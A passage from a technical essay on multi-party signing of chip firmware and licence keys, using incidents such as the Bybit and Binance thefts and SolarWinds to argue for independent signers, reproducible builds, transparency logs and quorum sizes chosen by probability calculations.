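The scheme suits short-lived secrets, such as sealed bids, because the deposits must stay in place until the secret no longer matters. A firmware key might need protection for ten years, and the deposits would have to be large enough to deter someone whom a foreign government had offered a fortune. A more basic problem is that the scheme deters collusion by making joint computation on the shares impractical, and threshold signing requires such computation. The scheme might protect the pieces of an offline backup, but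 it doesn't seem usable for the shares that sign firmware.

### Separate employers and separate countries

None of these schemes helps much if the signers all answer to the same authority. A chief executive could order five employees to sign, or a court could compel five residents of one country. If the order were lawful, as it might be, the signers would have no reason to fear being identified.

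Choosing signers from different employers and countries makes collusion harder. A conspirator has to approach people who may never have met, who have different bosses and live under different laws, and any of them might go to the police. This approach requires no new cryptography and works with every kind of quorum. It also makes the assumption behind snitching schemes more plausible, because rivals have less reason to trust one another. Independence between signers therefore probably does more to prevent collusion than any refinement of the signature scheme.

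Signers from different governments or companies may still have reasons to collude. Two allied governments may want the same back door, and two companies may depend on the same customer. If a foreign ministry misuses its key, a signature that identifies the ministry may lead to a diplomatic protest but is unlikely to put anyone in prison.

Distance also makes it harder for signers to watch each other. The officers at a DNS root key ceremony can inspect the bags, hear a colleague object and see who is holding each credential. A remote signer sees only a message on a screen, and can't tell whether the person at the other end has given the password to an assistant or is signing under threat. In the THORChain theft, nobody was tracking which validator made the sessions fail.

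It is hard to say how much deterrence is lost. OECD (2025) reports less bribery in experiments where governments make decisions more openly, but this is a correlation, and it concerns public scrutiny rather than observation by colleagues in the same room. The Munich officials knew what their partners were doing, and it made them more corrupt. Deterrence seems to depend on whether the observer shares in the proceeds. The DNS officers are useful observers partly because they don't work for ICANN.

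A chipmaker can have both independent signers and people who can watch each other. Each of five organisations could keep its own key in a module and require two of its staff to be in the room when it signs. Under a 3-of-5 multisignature check, staff could collude only if six people across three organisations took part, and the signatures on each file would identify those organisations. The heads of three organisations could still order their staff to sign, but anyone in the three rooms could refuse or tell someone.

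## When honest signers or sound keys approve the wrong thing

An honest signer can catch a bad request only if it looks wrong. Attackers who can disguise a request, or take over the system that passes requests to the keys, don't have to steal a key or bribe anyone. Two cryptocurrency exchanges, Bybit and Binance, lost enormous sums this way. The Bybit attackers fooled people, but the Binance attackers seem to have succeeded without having to.

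### Bybit: three people and one false screen

Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet that worked like the multisignature check proposed for chips. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that carried out a transaction only after verifying signatures from three authorised people. Each kept a private key in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

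On 21 February 2025, three Bybit signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The website displayed the expected destination and amount but sent a different transaction to their devices. They signed it, the program controlling the wallet verified the three signatures as genuine, and the attackers took about 400,000 ether. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits blockchain software, puts the loss at $1.4 billion.

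Investigators, including the firm Verichains, traced the deception to Safe. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website's code two days before the theft. The altered code acted only on Bybit's transactions, so Safe's other customers had no reason to report a problem. The attackers removed it about two minutes after the theft.

The transaction the three people signed made the wallet run the attackers' code, which replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. The transaction itself paid out no money, but it let the attackers empty the wallet without any more signatures.

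The hardware wallets had received the real transaction and could in principle have exposed the fraud. But they showed it as a hash and technical data, and the signers had no independently calculated value to compare with the hash. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last and later admitted that he had not fully checked the details on the device. Like the primed nurses in Sydney, the signers had all received the same answer before they checked, so a fourth or fifth signer using the same website would probably have approved the transaction too.

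### Binance: valid signatures on the attackers' instructions

The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the Bybit theft. The analytics firm TRM Labs is highly confident that the same group robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026).

Binance published its own account on 3 November. Greig (2026), reporting on it for The Record, describes a campaign that began in June, when an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance found the malware and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, somebody offering a fake job persuaded another engineer to download a coding assignment containing malware, which Binance's security software missed.

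From that engineer's computer, the attackers used Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of two wallet engineers on 20 October. One of those computers held a stored access token that let its holder install programs on Binance's servers. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers reached an internal wallet-signing service and that their transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process.

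The first payments left at 20:05 UTC and totaled almost $400 million. Binance began investigating them, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed. These were ordinary payments signed with Binance's own keys.

The attackers used a different method for Binance 14, the exchange's largest Ethereum wallet, which held more than $2.5 billion in 64 kinds of asset. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that an Ethereum wallet can sign a short authorisation to follow a program's instructions from then on. The authorisation works only if it carries the wallet's next transaction number. Binance 14 was paying customers constantly, so the attackers couldn't predict this number. They obtained 50 signed authorisations with consecutive numbers and submitted them all at 20:20, and the 35th matched.

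About three and a half minutes later, a single transaction moved about $2.53 billion and left one ether behind. A second wallet, Binance 16, sent the attackers another 28,000 ether 24 seconds after that. The authorisation remained in force, and the attackers used it to take more than $800 million from a separate account that Binance 14 controlled. As Donnelly points out, changing the wallet's keys wouldn't have cancelled the authorisation. That required signing a new one with the same key.

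The total came to about $6.3 billion, and other companies froze a little under half of it. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the attackers' access.

### What is known about Binance's keys

The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. It said the attacker had submitted the withdrawals through a compromised service on Binance's systems. This was an early finding, and Binance had an interest in the answer. The company has said it will invite outside experts to review the incident but has not given a date.

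None of these accounts establishes whether Binance used threshold signing. In *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, Azuma (2026) assumes that an exchange of this size must keep key shares in hardware modules behind a policy engine, a program that checks each request against the company's rules. That is a reasonable guess about the industry, but it isn't evidence about Binance.

Azuma also argues that a thief who had the key wouldn't have needed to guess transaction numbers, so the 50 authorisations show that the attackers controlled the signing system instead. This argument seems weak, because Binance 14 would have kept paying customers either way, and a thief with the key would have had the same trouble predicting the next number. Stronger evidence is that wallets on Bitcoin, Tron and Ethereum, which use separate keys, all began paying the attackers within minutes. Control of one shared signing service would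 easily explain this, although a thief who found all the keys in one place could have done the same.

A human quorum almost certainly didn't approve each payment from Binance 14, which had sent 18.9 million transactions. Donnelly describes wallets of this kind as able to pay out without human involvement. If Binance required people to approve unusually large withdrawals, that rule was presumably part of the process the attackers bypassed.

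If Binance's account of the theft is right, splitting the keys wouldn't have prevented it. When five machines each help sign whatever the service requests, an attacker who hijacks the service can get a signature as easily as if there were only one machine. Splitting would still have made the keys themselves harder to steal. Attackers carried out that kind of theft in 2022, when they took a quorum of keys from the gaming network Ronin.

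### What a firmware signer can see

The most damaging signatures at both exchanges replaced a wallet's rules. Every firmware signature is similar because it authorises new code to run the chip. If that code contains a back door, revoking the signer's access won't remove the back door.

Firmware signers also have a harder time checking what they approve than Bybit's signers did. An expert can decode an Ethereum transaction in a few minutes, but a firmware image may contain millions of bytes, and nobody can tell from its hash what the code does. The signers can check only that the hash matches the file they meant to approve, and they usually learn which file that is from the company's build system.

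Attackers exploited this at the software company SolarWinds in 2020 by putting malware on the build server. While the server compiled the product, the malware replaced one source file with a version that had a back door, then put the original back. Reviewers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers received them. Five signers comparing hashes from that server would all have seen matching hashes.

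### Building the firmware separately

Each signer can avoid relying on the build server by compiling the approved source code on a separate machine. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. The steps are:

1. The developers publish the exact version of the source code, the compiler and the settings to all the signers.
2. Each signer downloads these, checks their hashes and compiles the firmware on a machine that the company's build administrators can't control.
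3. Each signer hashes the result before seeing anyone else's hash.
4. The signers compare their hashes with that of the official image, and sign only if they are identical.

Ordinary builds often fail this comparison even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may insert the time or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Engineers have to remove these differences one by one. This is worth doing before the first release, because signers who see harmless mismatches every month will learn to ignore mismatches.

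Volunteers who work on Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, already compile each release on their own machines and publish signed hashes for comparison. To insert a back door the way the SolarWinds attackers did, an attacker would have to tamper with all of those machines in the same way.

A matching hash shows that the firmware came from the approved source code, but that code may contain a back door. The builds could also share a malicious compiler, so at least one signer should build its compiler from source or get it independently of the others. A chipmaker may not want to give its source code to a signer that is a rival or a foreign government, but it could let that signer inspect and build the code in a secure room. The signer should bring its own computer, because otherwise it would have to trust what the chipmaker's computer displays.

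### Displaying and comparing the hash

The signer also needs to know that the machine with the key is signing the file they checked. That machine should receive the complete file, calculate the hash itself and display it on a screen that the computer sending the request can't alter. Bybit's hardware wallets came close to this, but the signers had no trustworthy value to compare with what the wallets displayed.

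People also tend to compare only the beginning and end of a long hash. An attacker can exploit this by making small, meaningless changes to a malicious image until its hash has the right first four and last four characters. With 16 possible values for each character, this takes about 16⁸ attempts, or 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer could manage within hours. The DNS root ceremony reduces this risk by having someone read out the whole hash as 32 words. A signer could also bring the hash from their own build on a memory card and let the signing machine compare every character.

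### Rules on every signing machine

Each machine that holds a key or key share can also apply a written policy before it responds. For firmware, the policy might be to refuse a request unless:

- the machine has the whole file, which also blocks the forgery that Varlakov described, where signers approve a bare hash;
- the hash matches the signer's own build;
- the file names the right chip and has a higher version number than the last release;
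- the file leaves the list of authorised signers alone, or the signer has separately confirmed the change;
- the machine has made fewer than two signatures that day.

Similar rules might have limited the damage at Binance. A rule against signing authorisations would have stopped the $2.53 billion transfer. The bitcoin payments looked more like normal business, so stopping them would have required limits on amounts and destinations. Binance says it has since strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service.

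Each signing machine has to apply the rules itself. If the machines instead trust one central program to apply them, an attacker who controls that program can get anything signed. Separate copies on each machine are little better if one administrator can update them all, as the stolen token at Binance might have allowed.

For a policy to be binding, the machines that enforce it must also form a blocking set, which means every quorum includes at least one machine that will refuse to sign a request that violates the policy. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that takes three machines. If only two enforce the policy, the other three can sign without them.

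### Waiting before the last signature

A delay gives people time to notice what the other checks missed. Many chips lack a secure clock, so the signing machines have to enforce the delay. They could send each proposed release to all five signers, wait 48 hours, and sign only if nobody objects. This would give the two signers who don't take part in a release a chance to stop it. An objection should perhaps trigger a review instead of permanently vetoing the release, because otherwise any one signer could block every security fix.

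The company can use the 48 hours to test the image on its own chips, but a careful attacker will plan for this. The SolarWinds back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

The delay does the most harm when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that a release would fix. In that case, a chipmaker could allow immediate release with four signatures instead of three. This would give attackers a reason to invent an emergency, but they would have to fool one more signer. The signers should also prepare for discovering a bad release too late to stop it. Binance improvised its response, which suggests writing and rehearsing the revocation procedure beforehand.

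### Public logs of firmware

None of these checks helps if a quorum of signers secretly makes a special firmware image for a few chips, because nobody else would see it and be able to object. A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a public list where the operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. A chip can refuse to run firmware that isn't on the list.

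The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, like the one that links an LMS signer's one-time keys to a single public key. Changing any old entry changes the single hash at the top, called the root. To show that a release is in a log of 1,000 entries, the operator supplies about ten intermediate hashes, which take 480 bytes if each is 48 bytes long. The chip then carries out these steps:

1. It hashes the firmware.
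2. It combines this hash with the supplied ones to calculate the root.
3. It verifies the log operator's signature on that root.
4. It checks the firmware signatures as usual.

The proof comes with the firmware, so the chip can check it without an internet connection. Like a multisignature check, this check has to be in the permanent boot code. The chip still needs its version counter, because an old release with a known flaw remains in the log forever.

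Web browsers have relied on similar logs for years to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. The phone enforces this rule, which protects the user's data but doesn't stop a server from starting unlisted software.

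A chipmaker's most useful check is a simple comparison of the log with its own signing records. A log entry without a matching signing session means somebody has misused or stolen the key. Each of the five signers can run this comparison automatically. The log also partly solves a problem Petrie and Aarne raised, that a signer can't easily prove which updates they did *not* approve. If chips run only logged firmware, an auditor can read one list instead of inspecting every chip.

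Logging a release doesn't show whether the firmware is safe. If attackers publish a malicious release under an ordinary version number, chips will install it. Outsiders can't examine a release if they see only its hash, so the chipmaker would have to publish the image, and preferably the source code, for them to be of much help. People also have to check the log often. Most of the Binance money left in about 20 minutes, and a log read once a day wouldn't have prevented a theft that fast. A log is much more useful with a delay, provided the signing machines publish each proposed release at the start of the 48 hours. But an attacker who has stolen the keys can skip the delay, and then the log can only reveal the theft.

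### Witnesses for the log

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the public a clean one and giving a few chips a proof from the other. An isolated chip in a data centre can't compare its version with anyone else's.

Witness cosigning deals with this. Independent organisations, called witnesses, each remember the last root they signed. When the operator presents a new root, it must also supply hashes proving that the new log contains everything in the old one, in the same order. A witness signs only if the proof is correct, and the chip accepts a root only with enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't need to see the firmware, so a rival chipmaker could be one.

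Requiring more signatures raises the number of dishonest witnesses the operator needs to get two conflicting roots accepted. Suppose the chip requires signatures from k of w witnesses. Two conflicting roots need 2k signatures between them, and an honest witness will sign only one of the two. If d dishonest witnesses sign both, the operator can collect at most 2d + (w − d) signatures, so it needs at least 2k − w dishonest witnesses.

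| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two versions | Absent witnesses that stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 3 |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions of the log approved. The operator shows one version to two honest witnesses and the other to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness signs both. The honest witnesses would discover this if they published the roots they had signed, but perhaps only after some chips had installed the hidden firmware. A 5-of-7 rule looks better because it would take three witnesses to deceive the chip and three to stop a release.

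Witness signatures also take up space. With ML-DSA-87, the signatures and public keys of five witnesses and the log operator total about 43 kilobytes, roughly twice as much as a 3-of-5 firmware check needs. A chip may also outlast some of the witness organisations, so the chipmaker needs a safe way to replace them, with the same precautions as for replacing signers.

### People and automatic co-signers

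Witnesses sign automatically and cannot evaluate firmware, but they are useful because each checks one exact rule and keeps a record of what it has signed. An automatic co-signer that approves every request is far less useful. It makes the key harder to steal but does not stop bad requests.

Co-signers that approve every request also weaken a quorum. If *a* of the *n* signers do this, an *m*-of-*n* rule screens requests only as well as an (*m* − *a*)-of-(*n* − *a*) rule. For example, a chipmaker that runs two such co-signers automatically in a 3-of-5 group effectively has a 1-of-3 rule, because an attacker has to deceive only one of the other three signers.

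A machine with good rules compares every digit of a hash at any time of day, and nobody can rush or flatter it. But it can't detect that a request is strange unless somebody anticipated the problem. A machine checking version numbers would not have taken the fake job offer at Binance into account. A person might connect an odd job interview with an unexpected release a month later, or phone the developer who supposedly asked for it.

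For a rarely used firmware root key, the chipmaker can combine automated checks with human judgment. Each signer's machine could block any file that fails the written rules, and the signer could then decide whether the release makes sense. The signer should be able to reject a file that passes the checks but not approve one that fails, because an attacker who can fool the signer could otherwise persuade them to override the checks.

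The service in Petrie's design would sign two billion licences a day, which would make it resemble a Binance hot wallet. The rules that people approve for its signing machines should therefore limit how many licences the machines may issue and to which chips. Each machine would need to enforce those limits itself, even when a valid internal service sends a request that exceeds them.

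## How many signers: the arithmetic of theft and lockout

A chipmaker that has decided where to enforce its quorum still has to choose m and n. If the signers are independent, basic probability gives the chances of theft and lockout.

### Two binomial sums

Let c be the chance that an attacker gains control of a particular signer within a year, whether by stealing their key, bribing them or taking over their computer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that the attacker controls three particular signers and not the other two is c³(1 − c)². There are ten ways to pick three signers from five, so the chance of controlling exactly three is ten times that. Adding the chances of controlling exactly four and all five gives the total. For any quorum, with C(n, i) as the number of ways to pick i signers from n:

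P(theft) = Σ C(n, i) · cⁱ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from m to n

Now let u be the chance that a particular signer is unavailable when the company needs a signature. The company can't sign if at least n − m + 1 signers are missing, so:

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, j) · uʲ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − m + 1 to n

Raising m removes terms from the first sum and adds terms to the second, so theft becomes less likely and lockout more likely. Raising n while m stays the same does the reverse, because the attacker has more people to target and the company has more substitutes.

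Here are the results if c is 2% and u is 5%. Both inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

| Quorum | Theft within a year | Lockout when a signature is needed |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 2% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.026% | 0.0006% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0005% | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% | 0.38% |

A 3-of-7 rule, like the one for the DNS root, suits a key that must never stop signing, and 5-of-7 suits one that must never sign wrongly. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 reduces the risk of both lockout and theft, so on these figures a company should add as many signers as it can afford.

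The smallest numbers in the table are the least reliable. If c is really 4%, the theft risk is nearly 8 times the table's figure for 3-of-5 and 31 times its figure for 5-of-7.

### Weighing theft against delay

The best quorum depends on K, the cost of a theft divided by the cost of one delayed release. For a company with one release a year, 5-of-7 has a lower expected cost than 4-of-7 only if K is above about 680. With four releases a year, there are four chances of a delay, so K has to be above about 2,700. Ratios this high seem plausible for a firmware root key but are harder to justify for a licence key, because a lockout could shut down customers' computers.

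Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, study the same trade-off for people who guard their own money. They describe a quorum by the fraction τ = m/n and derive the best value as

τ* = √((b − a)/(ab))

Here a measures how quickly a higher threshold locks out the owner, and b how quickly it shuts out an attacker. Their example, with a = 1 and b = 2.5, gives a threshold of 0.77, or roughly 3-of-4. The curves are only illustrations, since the owner in this example would be locked out 30% of the time.

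Quorums that require the same fraction of signers can also carry very different risks. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent and leave the difference to later research. With the inputs used above, the theft risk for 4-of-6 is 0.0002%, about 500 times lower than for 2-of-3, and the lockout risk is less than a third as high.

Ray and Saraswathi conclude that the owner should raise the threshold when keys become either more reliable or more secure. The binomial sums support this for reliability. If each signer is unavailable only 1% of the time, the lockout risk for 5-of-7 falls from 0.38% to 0.003%, so there is little reason to avoid it. But the sums contradict the conclusion about security. If c, the chance that a given signer is compromised, falls from 2% to 0.2%, theft is already so unlikely under 4-of-7 that a fifth signature is worth requiring only if K, the harm from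 theft relative to lockout, is above 6 million. The results differ because "more secure" means different things in the two models. In Ray and Saraswathi's model, better security makes each extra signature a bigger obstacle, whereas in the binomial model it makes every signer harder to compromise, so the signatures already required give more protection.

Signers don't have to count equally. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) examines which rule works best when credentials have different weaknesses. In one case, each regular credential has a 1% chance of getting lost and a 1% chance of leaking, while each weak one has a 30% chance of getting lost but never leaks. The best rule accepts either a majority of the regular credentials or any single weak one. This is safe only because the weak credentials never leak, which can't be guaranteed for any real signing key. In the opposite case, adding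 two credentials that leak 30% of the time but never get lost reduces the chance of failure about tenfold. The owner always has them, so requiring them as well gives a thief more to collect without locking the owner out.

### One event that compromises everyone

These calculations assume that problems affect each signer independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a single event that gives the attacker control of every signer, such as a flaw in software they all use, the theft risk becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × P(theft), which is 0.108% for 3-of-5 and 0.100% for 5-of-7. The risk for 5-of-7 is then only 7% lower than for 3-of-5, whereas it was about 1,200 times lower without the shared event.

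The shared event accounts for about 5% of each signer's risk but 93% of the theft risk under 3-of-5. Halving its probability would remove about six times as much theft risk as changing from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the calculation is a version of their beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others, here about 5%. Sagan's aircraft engines are a similar case, because some failures destroyed the other engines too. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of the manual for a reliability-analysis program, the basic model assumes that the shared cause disables every component in the group and neglects combinations of independent failures. Under those assumptions, 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 would have the same theft risk.

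Real attacks often fall between two extremes: signers being compromised independently and all of them being compromised at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody capable goes after the signers, and in the tenth a skilled group attacks all of them, with a 20% chance of success against each. Every signer's average risk is still 2% a year, but the theft risk for 3-of-5 is 0.58%, about 75 times the figure in the table, because the compromises tend to happen in the same year. For 5-of-7 it is 0.047%, so extra signers still help a great deal against an attacker who has to compromise each one separately.

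Absences can have a common cause too. A 1% chance of a pandemic or an airline strike that keeps all seven signers at home would far outweigh the 0.0006% lockout risk for 3-of-7.

### Quorums that were weaker than they looked

Ronin, the gaming network, required five of nine validators to approve each withdrawal. If the nine validators had been independent, each with a 2% annual risk of compromise, the theft risk would have been about 1 in 2.7 million a year.

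In fact, Sky Mavis, the company that created Ronin, controlled four of the nine. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the attackers got the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked for help with a surge of users from the Axie DAO, an organisation that ran another validator. The DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, attackers used an employee's access to get into Sky Mavis's systems, took control of its four validators, and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature. Breaking into one company was enough, so if Sky Mavis had a 2% chance of a break-in like this, the true theft risk was 1 in 50.

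Even without the forgotten permission, the attackers would have needed only one of the five outside validators. If each compromise had a 2% chance, the theft risk would be about 1 in 520, still thousands of times higher than the nominal figure. The theft was discovered six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis planned to require eight of the nine validators and to add more. Under an 8-of-9 rule, two absent validators are enough to stop signing. If each validator had a 5% chance of being absent, the lockout risk would rise from 0.003% to 7%, although servers are usually more reliable than that.

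Harmony's Horizon bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between networks, lost $100 million three months after Ronin. Halborn, a security company, blames the bridge's 2-of-5 rule, which let the attackers approve any transaction with two stolen keys. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* adds that Harmony itself had encrypted and stored the keys. No single machine had access to more than one unencrypted key, but the attackers decrypted several. *North Korean hackers were behind the $100 million Harmony crypto heist* (Ligon, 2022) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic traced the theft to the Lazarus Group, a state-sponsored team with the time and skill to attack several keys at once.

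Harmony then raised the quorum on the Ethereum side to 4-of-5. If the signers were independent, this would reduce the theft risk almost 5,000-fold. The real improvement was presumably much smaller if the same company still managed all the keys the same way.

The Chainflip theft of November 2026 is the most extreme case. With 150 independent validators and a 2% risk for each, the chance of an attacker controlling 100 of them would be about 1 in 10¹³⁰, but one flaw in a shared networking library seems to have been enough. Chainflip says an automated monitor detected the first theft within eight minutes, but its warning went to a channel that didn't alert anyone, because the monitor was still being tested and had raised false alarms. A team member raised the alarm an hour after the theft.

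### Separating the signers

For a chipmaker, these are the main things that signers may have in common:

| Shared factor | One event that could affect several signers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | An order from a manager, or a break-in like the one at Sky Mavis | Choose signers from different organisations |
| Site | A fire, flood or burglary | Keep the keys in different cities |
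| Software | A flaw like the one at Chainflip | Use different implementations and operating systems |
| Module vendor | A bad or malicious firmware update | Buy modules from different makers |
| Administrator | A stolen login that opens several machines or cloud accounts | Give each signer their own administrator |
| Legal jurisdiction | A court order or a new law | Choose signers in different countries |

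Any m signers can sign together, and any n − m + 1 can block signing, so at a minimum no group of either size should have a factor in common, such as an employer. Under 3-of-5, at most two signers should share an employer, so the signers must come from at least three employers. Under 4-of-7, three signers can share an employer, and three employers are still enough. Under 5-of-7, any three signers can block signing, so at most two should share an employer, and at least four employers are needed. The same limits apply to sites, vendors and any other shared factor.

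Meeting this minimum doesn't make the signers independent. Suppose two of five signers have the same administrator, so that an attacker has the usual 2% chance of getting both and otherwise gets neither. The theft risk for 3-of-5 then rises from 0.008% to 0.12%, exactly the risk for 2-of-3 with three independent signers.

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* discusses which parts of a power station to group together when estimating common-cause failures, based on factors such as design, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. At one reactor in 1998, the packing that seals pumps failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps, which the operators had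 presumably counted on not to fail together. Similarly, two brands of hardware module might contain the same cryptographic library, and two software companies might rent servers from the same cloud provider. A chipmaker should ask vendors what is inside their products before treating them as independent.

On the other hand, the NRC report found no further failures of this kind in that type of pump between 2006 and 2020. Different equipment seems to help, even when some parts are the same. But it costs more to maintain, and a less familiar product may be less secure, which would raise c for the signer who uses it.

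### Absent signers and lost keys

The 5% figure for u describes people who are ill, travelling or asleep, and a lockout caused by their absence ends when somebody comes back. A lockout is permanent if enough keys or shares are lost for good.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not decrypt the result of its own online election. Three trustees each kept part of the decryption key, and all three had to take part so that no two could secretly read the votes. One trustee lost their part, and the association had to nullify the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association decided to switch to a 2-of-3 rule.

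If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their part, the chance of losing the result falls from 3% under the old rule to 0.03% under the new one, but two dishonest trustees can now decrypt the votes. The association can hold another election if it loses the result, whereas a chipmaker can't recall millions of chips if three people lose their smart cards.

Lost keys also accumulate if nobody checks for them. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance per year of permanently losing their key. After ten years without any checks, each signer has a 9.6% chance of having lost it, and the chance of permanent lockout is 0.75% under 3-of-5 and 2.3% under 5-of-7. If the company instead tests every key once a year and replaces the missing ones, the ten-year risk under 3-of-5 is 0.01%. The DNS root's recovery shareholders go through a yearly test of this kind.

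Undetected thefts add up in the same way. An attacker who has a 2% chance per year of stealing each signer's share, and who keeps every stolen share, has a 4.6% chance of reaching a 3-of-5 quorum within ten years. If the signers refresh their shares every year and shut the attacker out of their machines each time, the ten-year risk is about 0.08%.

A stolen key can count both towards the number an attacker needs to sign and towards the number of losses that locks the company out. *Asynchronous Authentication* distinguishes a leaked credential, which the owner still has, from a stolen one, which only the attacker has. If signing takes three of five keys, a burglar who copies three can sign, but the company can still sign too and may be able to install a new list of signers. If the keys are on smart cards and the burglar takes three cards and their PINs, the burglar can sign and the company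 can't.

### Recovery quorums

A company can prepare for permanent loss of the key by giving a second group the power to restore it or appoint new signers. The key is then lost only if both groups fail. But a thief can attack whichever group is weaker, as with a hardware module's administrator cards.

The table adds two possible recovery quorums to a 3-of-5 signing quorum. It keeps the 2% risk of compromise and the 1% risk of losing a key each year, and assumes that the signing and recovery groups have nothing in common.

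| Arrangement | Theft within a year | Permanent loss within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 alone | 0.008% | 1 in 100,000 |
| With 2-of-3 recovery | 0.13% | 1 in 340 million |
| With 5-of-7 recovery | 0.008% | 1 in 3 billion |

The small recovery group makes theft 16 times as likely. The larger one adds almost nothing to the theft risk and protects better against loss, because losing three of seven keys is less likely than losing two of three. It would be slow to assemble, but that matters little because it may never have to meet. The very small probabilities again assume independent failures, and a single fire can destroy all the cards if the company keeps both sets in one building.

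A recovery group can also be hard to recruit. *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* (2020) points out that a bank might be willing to guard a share of a customer's key but not to go online every time a customer enrols or signs. Its protocol lets such a party stay offline until it is needed. But a thief who copies an inactive party's share may go unnoticed for years.

Another way to reduce the danger is to limit what a thief can do with the recovery material. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes an active wallet with one quorum and a recovery wallet with another. The owners prepare in advance transactions that can only move money into the recovery wallet. Somebody who steals one of these transactions can cause a nuisance by sending it but can't take the money.

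A chipmaker whose chips check several signatures could adapt this idea. While all five signers have their keys, they would approve an update that replaces the list of signers with a reserve list, and store the approved file. If three signers later lost their keys, anyone with the file could install it, and the reserve signers would take over. A thief with only the file could force the switch to the reserve signers but couldn't sign any firmware. The reserve signers would need protection as strong as the original group's from the day the file is created, because a thief with the file and a quorum of reserve keys could take over the chips.

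Ray and Saraswathi suggest lowering the threshold after a set time instead. Owners gradually lose keys, so a wallet might require four of five signatures at first, then accept three if nobody has moved the money for a year. In their model a falling threshold is usually best, but the threshold should rise if the attacker's chances grow much faster than the owner's chances decline. A firmware key that signs for a decade might need a rising threshold, because every signing session gives an attacker another opportunity. A falling threshold would require a secure clock on the chip, or the chip's owner could set the time forward and reach the lower threshold early.

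## Assigning signers and quorums to chip governance keys

A firmware root key signs a few times per release, while a licence key might have to sign billions of times a day. These two keys and the key that changes the list of signers each need a different quorum. The licence key is the hardest to assign, because chips stop working without it and governments that distrust one another may all want a say in its use.

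### If a licence key leaks or disappears

Petrie calls the on-chip circuits that check licences "security blocks". Each one performs a simple but essential function, such as routing data, until its allowance of computation runs out.

A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the off-switch on every chip that trusts the key. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable those chips. Petrie suggests guarding against theft with a quorum of independent parties, hardware modules, and separate keys for different batches of chips. Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in several places, hardware modules, and strict physical security to protect the key from destruction.

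Separate batch keys limit the damage from any one theft. With ten keys for a million chips, a thief who gets one key can license only 100,000 chips. But if the same people keep all ten keys in the same modules, a thief who gets one will probably get the rest. Giving each key to an unrelated group would avoid this, but would make it about ten times as likely that some group loses its key. Petrie wants the public key built into the circuit so that nobody can configure it wrongly. Each new key would then require changing the masks that the factory uses to pattern the chip, so the batches would have to be large.

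Licences that last for days would let chips keep running while operators repair a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. But a chip's allowance resets to zero when it loses power, so a chip that restarts during an outage cannot run until new licences arrive.

### Two billion licences a day

With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, Petrie's example needs two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

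(Petrie's own total for five years, 36 trillion, is ten times too high. The same figures give 3.65 trillion, which makes an accidental repeat of a block's random number even less likely than the paper estimates.)

If three people had to approve each licence and each approval took one second, which is too short to check anything, the system would need about 208,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Demand would also come in bursts. After a power cut at a data centre with 100,000 chips, the owner would need 100 million licences at once. A service sized for the average load would take 72 minutes to supply them, even if it supplied no one else.

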